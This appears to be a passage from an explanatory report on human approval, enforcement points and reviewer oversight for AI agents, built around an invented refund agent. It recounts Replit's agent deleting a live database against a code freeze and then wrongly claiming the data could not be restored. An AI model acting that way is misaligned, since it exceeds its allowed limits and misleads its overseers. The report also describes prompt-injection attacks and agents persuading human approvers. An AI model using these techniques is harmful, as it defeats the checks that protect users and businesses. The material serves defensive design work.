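- Atypical behaviour, such as using a database outside the agent's normal work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Cases that users define for themselves, such as purchases above an amount they choose.

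IMDA's list is also too broad to apply literally. Payments and communications alone would require approval for 4,000 of the refund agent's 8,000 daily calls, and edits to customer records could add another 2,000. IMDA says approval points "can include" these actions, and elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The list therefore works better as a set of actions to consider than as a rule.

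Atypical behaviour is the most useful criterion to add, because the others sort actions by type and don't catch a familiar action in unusual circumstances. A $40 refund is normal, but it is unusual if it goes to a card other than the one used for the purchase, and may be unusual if it is the customer's fourth such refund in a month. The retailer could send these cases to a person whatever the amount.

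Approval can also cover more than one action. In a case study in IMDA's framework, Tencent's coding agent can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a type of command can be permanent within a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the system can request approval again. Standing approvals save time but would work badly for refunds, because an employee who approved "refunds to this customer" once would have authorised every later claim from that customer.

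The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents as well as a person approve high-stakes ones. The agencies don't define either level, say how many agents must agree, or require the agents to run on different models. The advice appears in a list about third-party components, so it isn't clear whether they mean it for every system.

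Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they share faults. Two agents built on one model may misread an email in the same way, and a hidden instruction that works on one could work on the other. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. The retailer could reduce the problem by giving its second agent only the order record and the proposed amount, so it never reads the customer's text. If the two agents disagreed, the case would go to an employee.

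The AI Act contains no comparable list of actions. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override or reverse a result, and interrupt the system.

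None of this requires approval before each action, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 also has a narrower purpose than a company's own approval policy. It aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so complying with it may not protect a company from large financial losses. It would apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but not to the refund agent. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, has people make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection. This is more specific than Article 14's requirements, and a reasonable way to meet them.

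Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. A company buying such a system therefore doesn't have to work out the measures alone, and can ask the provider for them in writing before it signs.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

IMDA's most complete example of the procedure comes from Dayos, a company in Singapore that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent that handles every internal request. The agent reads each ticket, works out how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

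Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

Tier 1 covers the 60% of tickets that have low severity and fully reversible actions, such as password resets, access requests and status questions. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who sent the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent revises it until it can close the ticket. No engineer takes part, but the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer checks a selection of these records in biweekly audits.

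In tier 2, which covers 30%, mistakes are moderately serious and only partly reversible. This tier includes corrections to how two systems exchange data and changes to the list of accounts in the bookkeeping software. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes up a proposed fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before it is applied.

The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10% of tickets (tier 3), which involve releasing software to live systems, changing security settings or modifying permissions. Dayos says it will reconsider some of them once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective.

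Dayos asks whether review is feasible, while the six agencies ask how likely an error is. Feasibility is worth knowing, but it measures how hard an action is to review, not how dangerous it is. A company that gives feasibility too much weight could automate an action because reviewing it is inconvenient.

Some of the tiers also look less safe than they first appear. The company can reverse a password reset by resetting the password again, but if the agent reset it for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The impostor would also be the person who confirms the agent's proposal. An access request in tier 1 also seems hard to distinguish from a permission change in tier 3, since granting access usually means changing a permission.

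People at Dayos decided which types of ticket belong in which tier, as the six agencies recommend. But the agent judges the complexity of each ticket, so one that it misreads could bypass the engineer. Refunds are easier to sort because ordinary software can compare an amount with a limit without using the model. The case study gives no figures on how often the agent sorted or resolved tickets wrongly, so it shows that the method is workable and cheap but not that the tiers are set correctly.

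### Choosing a refund threshold

Suppose an employee of the invented retailer needs three minutes to review a refund by reading the complaint and checking the order. The table compares three possible rules. The last column shows the most money that could be refunded on a normal day without review, assuming that every request ends in a refund at the top of its price range.

| Refunds a person reviews | Reviews a day | Staff time a day | Largest unreviewed total |
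|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 100 hours | $0 |
| $50 or more | 300 | 15 hours | Just under $85,000 |
| Above $500 | 30 | 1.5 hours | Just under $220,000 |

Reviewing everything would take about thirteen people working eight-hour days, which would leave the retailer little reason to use an agent. Reviewing refunds of $50 or more takes two people. Reviewing only those above $500 takes part of one person's morning, but it leaves out the 270 refunds from $50 to $500, which could add up to $135,000. A customer who hides a request for a $480 refund in a complaint would also avoid review.

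A rough calculation can help with the choice. If an employee costs $25 an hour, a three-minute review costs $1.25. Reviewing a $30 refund then pays for itself only if more than about one in 24 such refunds is a mistake that loses the whole amount. For a $620 refund, one in 500 is enough. (This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake, which is optimistic.)

So the right threshold depends on how often the agent overpays, which the retailer can't know before it starts. It could begin by sending the agent only 100 requests a day and reviewing all of them, which would take five hours a day. If the reviewers found no overpayments in the first 1,000 requests, the retailer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, reviews would pay for themselves only on refunds above about $417, so a threshold of $400 would be defensible. The Australian Signals Directorate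 and its partners similarly advise increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it again after failures.

The calculation only works for honest mistakes. Fraudsters who discover the threshold will stay below it. If they sent 200 emails in one day, each claiming $49 for a broken item, the agent could pay out $9,800 under either partial rule without a person seeing any of the claims. Receiving 1,900 small requests instead of 1,700 might look like a busy day. An agent could also get around the limit without meaning any harm, by paying a $620 claim as two refunds of $310.

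The retailer can catch the split payment by applying the threshold to the total the agent has refunded on an order. The second $310 refund would then need an employee's approval. The retailer could set a similar limit per customer and per bank card over a month.

A ceiling on all refunds together is cruder. Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, uses a ceiling on total payments for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. This works well because a company knows roughly what it will pay its staff, but refunds vary more. If the retailer's small refunds average $30, they come to $51,000 a day, and a ceiling of $60,000 would leave room for busy days. But the 200 fraudulent claims would bring the total to $60,800, so the ceiling would block only the last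 $800. It would be far more useful against a fault that paid every refund several times over.

Random checks would work better against the fraud. An employee reviewing 2% of small refunds would have checked 38 on the day of the attack, which would take just under two hours. On average, four of those would be fraudulent, and the chance of picking at least one is about 98%, though the employee might not recognise it as fraud. Checks after payment would not recover the money, but if they found fraud, the retailer could tighten its limits before the next day.

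### Low-risk tasks and high-impact actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they also explain how to approve high-impact actions, including the deletion of critical records. The advice on approvals would seem unnecessary if everyone followed the recommendation on tasks.

The most convincing explanation is that a low-risk task can lead to a high-impact action. An agent asked to tidy a customer database might decide to delete half of it. The agencies say that agents approved for low-risk tasks should not be able to "autonomously progress into higher-risk activities", and requiring a person's approval would stop them at that point. On this reading, the retailer may use its agent for ordinary refunds, but large ones fall outside the low-risk task and need approval.

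The recommendation may also be temporary. In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and to be cautious until security practices and standards mature. Approvals would then be for organisations that have moved on to riskier tasks. However, the agencies use the word "only" in the introduction and don't mention a later stage there, and they don't explain how to tell when practices have matured.

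Or the agencies may expect some readers to ignore their advice to keep agents to low-risk work. They note that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Advice on approvals is useful to organisations that use agents this way, even if the agencies would prefer that they had not started doing so.

The guide offers little support for the idea that a task becomes low-risk once a person approves its dangerous steps, though a deployer might find that interpretation convenient. It would also make the recommendation meaningless, because any task would qualify as low-risk as long as someone was there to click "approve", however poor their judgement.

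The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "high impact", and they don't say whether one high-impact action makes the whole task high-risk. Even without the deletion tool, the retailer would have to decide how to treat the 30 daily refunds above $500. It could treat them as part of a low-risk task, with approval as the safeguard, or as a separate task that the agent shouldn't have. A cautious retailer would give them to employees from the start, which would take the same 1.5 hours a day as approving them if the agent's summary saves employees no time.

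## Placing the controls outside the model

An agent's instructions can require it to get approval for large refunds, but nothing forces the model to comply, even when nobody is attacking it. Microsoft calls such instructions useful but unenforceable.

IMDA therefore prefers deterministic limits, which are fixed rules in ordinary software that produce the same result for the same request. Instead of telling an agent not to use a tool, the deployer can block the tool or give the agent read-only access. If steps must happen in a set order, the deployer can build that order into the workflow. For example, the software around the invented refund agent could reject any refund call until the agent has looked up the order. IMDA adds that prompts tend to vary between users, while a rule in the system can be the same for everyone.

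### What happened at Replit

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database it had been told not to touch. The agent belonged to Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

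Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025) also quotes a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

None of this affected what the agent could do. It had direct access to the live database during development because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. SaaStr also says that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the conversation.

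The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. The agent also wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty, but that explanation is model output, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Whatever the cause, the database would have rejected the command if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete data.

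Most of the details come from Lemkin and SaaStr, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which SaaStr believes would have prevented the loss. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

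Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, says the agent can't modify the live database and reads a read-only copy of it. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and applies them only after the user approves. A user who approves without reading the warning could still lose data.

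### What an enforcement point does

Separating the databases works for a coding agent because it can do most of its work on a copy. The refund agent has to pay real customers, so the retailer needs an enforcement point. This is software outside the model that every tool call must pass through, and it can allow, hold or refuse each one.

Suppose the refund agent wants to pay a customer $620 for a sofa:

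1. The model writes a tool call with the order number and the amount. No money has moved, because the call is still only text.
2. The enforcement point checks who is calling. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which other software can verify cryptographically, and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent.
3. It checks the action: whether this agent may issue refunds at all, and whether the call has the right format.
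4. It checks the context by looking up the order, the price, the payment card and any earlier refunds.
5. It applies the retailer's policy. Because $620 is above the limit, it holds the call and notifies an employee.
6. If the employee approves, the enforcement point sends the call to the payment software and returns the result to the model.
7. It records the call, the decision and the rule behind it, including when it refuses.

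The enforcement point has to look up the facts itself in step 4. If it took the order's price from the agent's call, a customer could hide a false price in an email and the agent might pass it on.

Ordinary access control usually stops after step 3. Microsoft explains that it can check whether a credential, such as a password or access token, may be used for a certain system, but it can't take into account what the agent did earlier in the conversation. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a token for posting to Slack, the workplace chat service. Using the token to post a meeting summary is fine, but using it becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The retailer could similarly use context by holding any email the agent writes after opening a second customer's orders.

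Banks are working on a longer version of this procedure. BIAN, a banking industry body, has the deployer register each task with a risk level and name an accountable owner before the system can record a decision. The agent then gets a token that covers only the permitted actions. Low- and medium-risk actions finish in a single exchange, while high-risk ones wait for a person. Naming an owner for every task would be excessive for a $38 kettle purchase, but the retailer could name one for the whole agent.

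### A rule for the refund agent

The invented retailer's refund rule might look like this in pseudocode, with $500 as the approval limit:

```
RULE for issue_refund(order, amount, card)

  new_total = refunds already made on order + amount

  REFUSE if caller is not the refund agent
  REFUSE if order does not belong to the customer in this task
  REFUSE if amount is zero or less
  REFUSE if new_total is more than the customer paid

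  HOLD   if new_total is more than $500
  HOLD   if card is not the card used for the purchase

  ALLOW  otherwise

If any check fails to run:             REFUSE
If no one answers a hold in 24 hours:  REFUSE
For any tool without a rule:           REFUSE
In every case:                         RECORD call, decision and rule
```

A $38 refund for the kettle passes every check. If the customer hides a request for $480 in the complaint, the enforcement point refuses it, even if the hidden text fooled the model, because the order shows that the customer paid $38. Because the rule adds up the refunds on an order, it also catches a $620 claim split into two refunds of $310.

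Even a short rule can fail if both $310 calls arrive at the same moment, because each check may find no earlier refund and allow the payment. The enforcement point should therefore handle calls on the same order one at a time. It should also tie an employee's approval to the exact order, amount and card, and check the rule again just before paying, in case something changed while the call was waiting.

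### Two specifications called ACS

A company can write its own enforcement point, but it may have to rewrite the rules whenever it changes the framework its agents run on. Microsoft says its customers were already adding such checks piecemeal throughout their code. Two specifications published in 2026 are meant to solve this problem. Both use the abbreviation ACS, so a vendor that advertises "ACS support" could mean either.

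The first is the Agent Control Standard, an open standard released as version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026. Michael Bargury, who co-created it, also co-founded the security company Zenity, and he and a Zenity colleague helped coordinate the project at launch. OWASP (2026) announced on 2 September that the standard had been donated to its generative AI security project.

The launch statement from the Agent Control Standard describes three layers. Instrument defines hooks, points where the agent's software pauses to get a decision from a separate program, the Guardian Agent. Trace defines how to record the agent's steps in existing formats for monitoring and security data. Inspect produces an inventory of the agent's models, tools, memory and other components.

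The *Agent Control Standard* makes only part of this mandatory. To conform, a deployment must support a core that includes hooks before and after each tool call and five possible decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask and defer. Trace, Inspect and the hooks for starting and stopping sub-agents are optional, although the standard recommends the sub-agent hooks where the software can detect those events. A product could therefore conform without keeping an inventory or reporting new sub-agents to the Guardian.

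The standard also leaves the Guardian's design open. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, explains that security vendors share the interface but build their own controls behind it. A Guardian could apply fixed rules like the one above or use another language model. Buyers should find out which, because prompt injection could also work against a Guardian that uses a model.

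Microsoft's Agent Control Specification focuses on the policy. The deployer writes a file that lists the rules and the points at which to apply them, and Microsoft's software evaluates it. The specification defines eight such points, including before and after each tool call. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. Programs in two programming languages load the same file, and both block a message to an outsider.

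The documentation for Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate (send to a person) and transform (for example, by removing private data from a reply). A warning lets the action go ahead, so it would be the wrong verdict for a $620 refund.

Microsoft's software also keeps no memory between checks. The program that runs the agent, called the host, must supply all the relevant facts each time and then carry out the verdict. If the retailer's host left out the first $310 refund, the policy would allow the second.

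| | Agent Control Standard | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| What it standardises | Messages between an agent's software and a Guardian; optional formats for traces and inventories | A policy file, eight checkpoints and the possible verdicts |
| What the deployer supplies | The rules, a Guardian, and an agent platform that obeys it | The rules, accurate facts for each check, a way to reach approvers, and a host that obeys the verdict |
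| Status | Version 0.1.0, now with OWASP | Public preview; details may change |

There is little evidence so far that deployers rely on either. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, says it is adopting the Agent Control Standard across its platform, but it is a founding contributor to the standard and sells agent security. OWASP's announcement gives no number of users. A copy of the project's README, also titled *Agent Control Standard*, lists a sample Guardian as planned for a later version, but the launch statement mentions existing reference implementations. A company that wants to build on the standard should first check which code it can run.

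Microsoft has somewhat better evidence. IBM reports that it has used the specification to build agents for clients, and KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix tried it in a private preview. But these endorsements appear on Microsoft's own page and don't include figures on how many agents use the specification or what it has blocked.

Companies can also buy similar controls ready-made. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* on Microsoft features that assess each agent's risk and can block its changes, require a person to step in, or shut it down.

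### Credentials that carry their own limits

An enforcement point is much safer if the agent has no lasting access of its own. Besides least privilege, IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions expire after a set time or when the session ends, and that the agent be unable to transfer them to another agent. The person who grants the permissions shouldn't be able to give the agent more access than they have themselves.

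The strictest version issues a new credential for each action. After allowing the kettle refund, the retailer's enforcement point could request a credential that works once, within one minute, for $38 on that order. An attacker who stole it could do very little. This approach would also prevent the kind of attack that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe, in which an intruder uses permissions left over from when an agent started. Short lifetimes leave fewer credentials to revoke in an emergency.

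This requires payment software that can issue and check such narrow credentials, and many older systems can't. Standards for it are also unfinished. At launch, the Agent Control Standard listed short-lived credentials and access granted only when needed as still in progress.

The company Terminal 3 puts the ceiling on its payroll agent's total payments in the agent's credential. The human resources director issues a separate credential for each monthly run, which also sets out which employee records the agent may use, the rates for mandatory contributions and the limits on expense claims. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside its terms.

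Salaries, identity numbers and bank details also stay inside that protected area. The agent receives only reference codes and general reasons why an item needs attention, so a hidden instruction can't make it reveal these details.

The ceiling is less useful against small errors. If base salaries came to $1 million and the director added a 5% margin, the agent could overpay by up to $50,000 without exceeding it. The account in IMDA's framework includes no tests or examples of blocked payments, and Terminal 3 sells data privacy technology. The case is therefore better evidence that the design can be built than that it prevents losses.

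### Refusing by default

A fail-safe default means the agent can't act when something is missing or broken. The last lines of the refund rule cover three such cases: a check that doesn't run, an approver who doesn't answer and a tool without a rule. IMDA's advice to deny by default covers the last two. When Microsoft's software fails, it denies the action, and its documentation requires the host to block an action that needs approval if there is no way to reach an approver.

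The drawback of refusal is that the agent can work only while the policy software is running. NHIMG, a trade publication on identities for software and AI, describes this as a trade-off between stronger control and the risk that automated work stops. In one of its examples, a customer-support agent halts before exporting account data because it can't reach the authorisation system.

For the refund agent, an hour's outage would delay about 83 requests. Most customers can wait an hour for a refund, so refusal is the better choice. The retailer needs to queue the refused requests, or those customers may never get their money. It might also let the agent keep looking up orders during an outage, since those calls change nothing. An agent that controls a hospital's ventilation would be a harder case, because stopping could itself be dangerous.

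A refusal can also come too late, after the payment software has received the refund request. If the connection then fails, the enforcement point can't confirm whether the money went out, and resending the request could pay the customer twice. Giving each refund a unique number, and reusing it for any retry, lets the payment software detect the repeat and ignore it.

### Where enforcement points fall short

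An enforcement point controls only the calls that pass through it. If the refund agent could use a browser where an employee was logged in to the payment provider's website, it could issue refunds there without triggering the rule. Similarly, Replit's protection covers only the live database that Replit manages. Users who connect their apps to outside databases would have to restrict the agent's access to those themselves.

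The retailer can close most of these gaps by keeping the payment credential only in the enforcement point and blocking the agent's other network connections. Aviatrix, which sells a firewall that does such blocking, argues for it in its endorsement of Microsoft's specification. Agents inside purchased software need separate treatment. The drug company MSD, another case in IMDA's framework, confines such agents to the vendor's own product by default, so they can't act across MSD's other systems. IMDA also advises deployers to attempt forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold, which can reveal routes they have missed.

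Fixed rules also can't judge most of what matters in a complaint. The refund rule can confirm that a customer bought a kettle for $38, but not that it arrived cracked. If fraudsters had really bought 200 items at $49 each, their false claims would pass every check in the rule. IMDA accepts that safeguards based on models can work best where a risk is hard to define, such as harmful content. Microsoft's specification lets a policy use the results of such models.

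A sensible way to combine the two is to let a model make the decision stricter but never looser. A program that looks for hidden instructions could then turn an "allow" into a "hold", but no model could release a $620 refund. At worst, a fooled model could fail to add a safeguard or send too many harmless claims to employees.

Each check also takes time. If the retailer used all eight of Microsoft's checkpoints and the agent handled the kettle request in its own session, making one tool call at a time, there would be 22 checks: eight around the four tool calls, ten around the model's five replies, and four at the start and end. At 20 milliseconds each, they would add less than half a second. If each check called a language model and took two seconds, they would add 44 seconds, which is acceptable for email but not for a customer waiting in a live chat. Checking only before tool calls would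 cut the number of checks to four.

Finally, the enforcement point is a new single point of failure. An attacker who took it over would have the payment credential and could also change the rules. A typo could do similar damage. If someone set the approval threshold to $5,000 instead of $500, all 30 daily refunds that need approval might go out without it. Microsoft's policy files can inherit rules from a shared parent file, which saves work but could spread such an error to every agent in the company. The retailer should require a second person to approve rule changes and test each new version on requests with known answers, including the $620 sofa refund, before using it.

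## Keeping human review effective

When the hypothetical retailer's enforcement point holds a $620 sofa refund, an employee must click "approve" before the money is sent. This step protects the retailer only if the employee would reject an incorrect refund. Studies of people supervising agents suggest that many reviewers wouldn't, particularly after a long run of valid requests.

The largest test comes from Anthropic, an AI company whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session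 and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But the planted commands were blatant, and wrong refunds are usually harder to spot.

### How approval becomes a habit

Automation bias tends to grow as a system proves reliable. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. An employee who checks 300 refunds a day is exposed to both. If 297 of them are correct, the employee has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and that expectation makes the three incorrect ones easy to miss.

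Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely. (They may also reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.)

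Smaller studies asked people about their approvals. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If so, software that widens an agent's permissions after a run of approvals may be relying on approvals that users gave without thinking.

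Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. Some reports had both problems.

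As users gain experience, however, they appear to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent. In a February 2026 Anthropic study of agent autonomy, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Among the most experienced users, that share rose above 40%, and the interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. Monitoring can work for code, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version, but it works badly for refunds, because the money has gone by the time anyone interrupts.

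### Why attentive reviewers still miss errors

Reviewers can also miss errors when they are looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, even though the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

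Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The retailer should therefore probably choose reviewers for their knowledge of refunds and fraud rather than of AI.

Expertise is less dependable when an attacker has taken over the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's advice on whom to hire. 8.6% of participants noticed a problem, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The researchers attribute this to experts trusting the agent's process and neglecting the content.

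The OWASP Top 10 (Sotiropoulos et al.) lists this as ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer hides an instruction in a complaint about a sofa, and the agent reports, "Photo checked, matches a known manufacturing fault." The enforcement point correctly holds the $620 refund, but the employee reads the explanation and approves the refund without opening the photo. The attacker has got past a control outside the model by using the model to persuade the employee who operates that control.

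An agent's explanation can mislead reviewers even when no attacker is involved. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One believed that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart because its log recorded three, but the cart held two.

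The researchers then built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed errors were more confident than before. A company that chose its approval screen by review speed or reviewers' reported confidence could easily pick a worse one.

### What to show the reviewer

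IMDA advises deployers to keep approval requests short and clear, state the risk, and avoid long logs and raw data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of a request matter. In the study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

In one of the paper's examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object. The study compared four kinds of request, with 20 volunteers for each.

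| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step, which only rearranged the facts, may have had no effect, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about one harmful request in four. IMDA's advice to be brief should be applied with some care, because the shortest request did worst. A good request states the consequence in a line or two and makes the evidence easy to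 find.

For the sofa, the retailer might use something like this:

```
Pay $620 to a card ending 4471?

WARNING   The customer paid with a different card (ending 9026)
Order     Sofa, $620, delivered 3 March
History   Two other refunds this month, $410 in total
Claim     "Leg broken on arrival"   [open photo]

[Approve]   [Change amount]   [Refuse]
```

The first four lines come from the order and payment records, so the agent can't alter them. The agent's recommendation is left out on purpose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. The retailer could reveal the recommendation after the employee has chosen, and ask for a second look if the two differ.

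IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score. If the model produces the score, a hidden instruction that manipulates the model's other output could also raise the score, so a warning based on records is safer. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a security vendor's summary, likewise recommends showing where content came from and making high-impact actions look different from routine ones.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. For complex commands, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation that includes side effects. In IMDA's example, CodeBuddy explains that a command will back up a database and won't change the original.

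The explanation helps people who can't read the command, but they depend on it being true. IMDA's example is in the first person ("I'm going to create a full backup"), so the agent may well write these explanations itself, which would leave them open to ASI09. The case study doesn't cover how Tencent checks the explanations or how often they are wrong.

### Fewer requests and slower decisions

CodeBuddy also makes fewer requests by reading files without asking. A company can relax the rules for edits in a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, and tighten them where the agent can reach live systems or passwords.

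GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began giving its developers coding agents in October 2025. After the first phase, it let users opt for sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where an agent's mistakes can't reach other systems. Agents can run some commands in these sandboxes without constant approval, an option GovTech introduced to reduce the mental load on approvers. IMDA's account has no figures on how many approval requests this removed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* adds that automatic approval inside a sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration.

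The invented refund agent could read old orders and draft emails in a sandbox, but a refund has to reach a real bank account, so sandboxes wouldn't shorten the queue of refunds.

For the decisions that remain, IMDA suggests asking reviewers for more than a yes or no. Reviewers can edit an agent's plan before the agent starts. The refund reviewer, for example, might change $620 to $90 for a replacement leg, which is hard to do without thinking about the claim. For high-risk actions, the deployer can also require a written justification. If writing one takes a minute, this would add half an hour a day for the 30 refunds above $500, but five hours for all 300 refunds of $50 or more. IMDA suggests requiring a reason for both approvals and rejections, because if only rejections needed one, tired reviewers would have another motive to approve.

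Reviewers who have to write down their reasons may start copying phrases, and extra warnings can backfire. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because the warnings made it look transparent. They conclude that a warning should interrupt the task and make checking easy. A button that opens the photo of the sofa does this better than a banner saying that AI can make mistakes.

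### Competence and bias in the guidance

IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and making sure they know the subject well enough to judge the agent's actions. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain why it acted. X0PA, the recruitment software company, trains its users to watch for candidates with unusual career paths, whom its agents may misread.

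Reviewers' skills can also fade after training. Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills in the underlying work. At the invented retailer, each reviewer could decide a few claims a day without an agent. These recommendations are based mainly on research on older kinds of automation, and there is still little evidence for agents.

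The other two documents say much less about the reviewer.

| | IMDA | Six-agency guide | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Names it and suggests countermeasures | Not discussed | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it |
| Competence | Training and subject expertise | General AI literacy across the organisation | Overseers need competence, training and authority |
| Fatigue | Short requests; response times | Not discussed | Not discussed |
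| Quality of review | Override rates, response times, unusual reviewers | Tests of whether agents can get around human review | No measure |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set out when a person must approve an agent's action, but not how to tell whether that person is paying attention. They recommend neutral wording in tool descriptions, because persuasive descriptions can sway an agent's choice of tool. They don't recommend the same for an agent's descriptions of its own actions, which can sway a reviewer in the same way. A deployer could follow their guide's advice on approvals and still have a tired, untrained employee review 300 requests a day.

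The AI Act's requirements are firmer but brief. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers. But awareness may not help much, since the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

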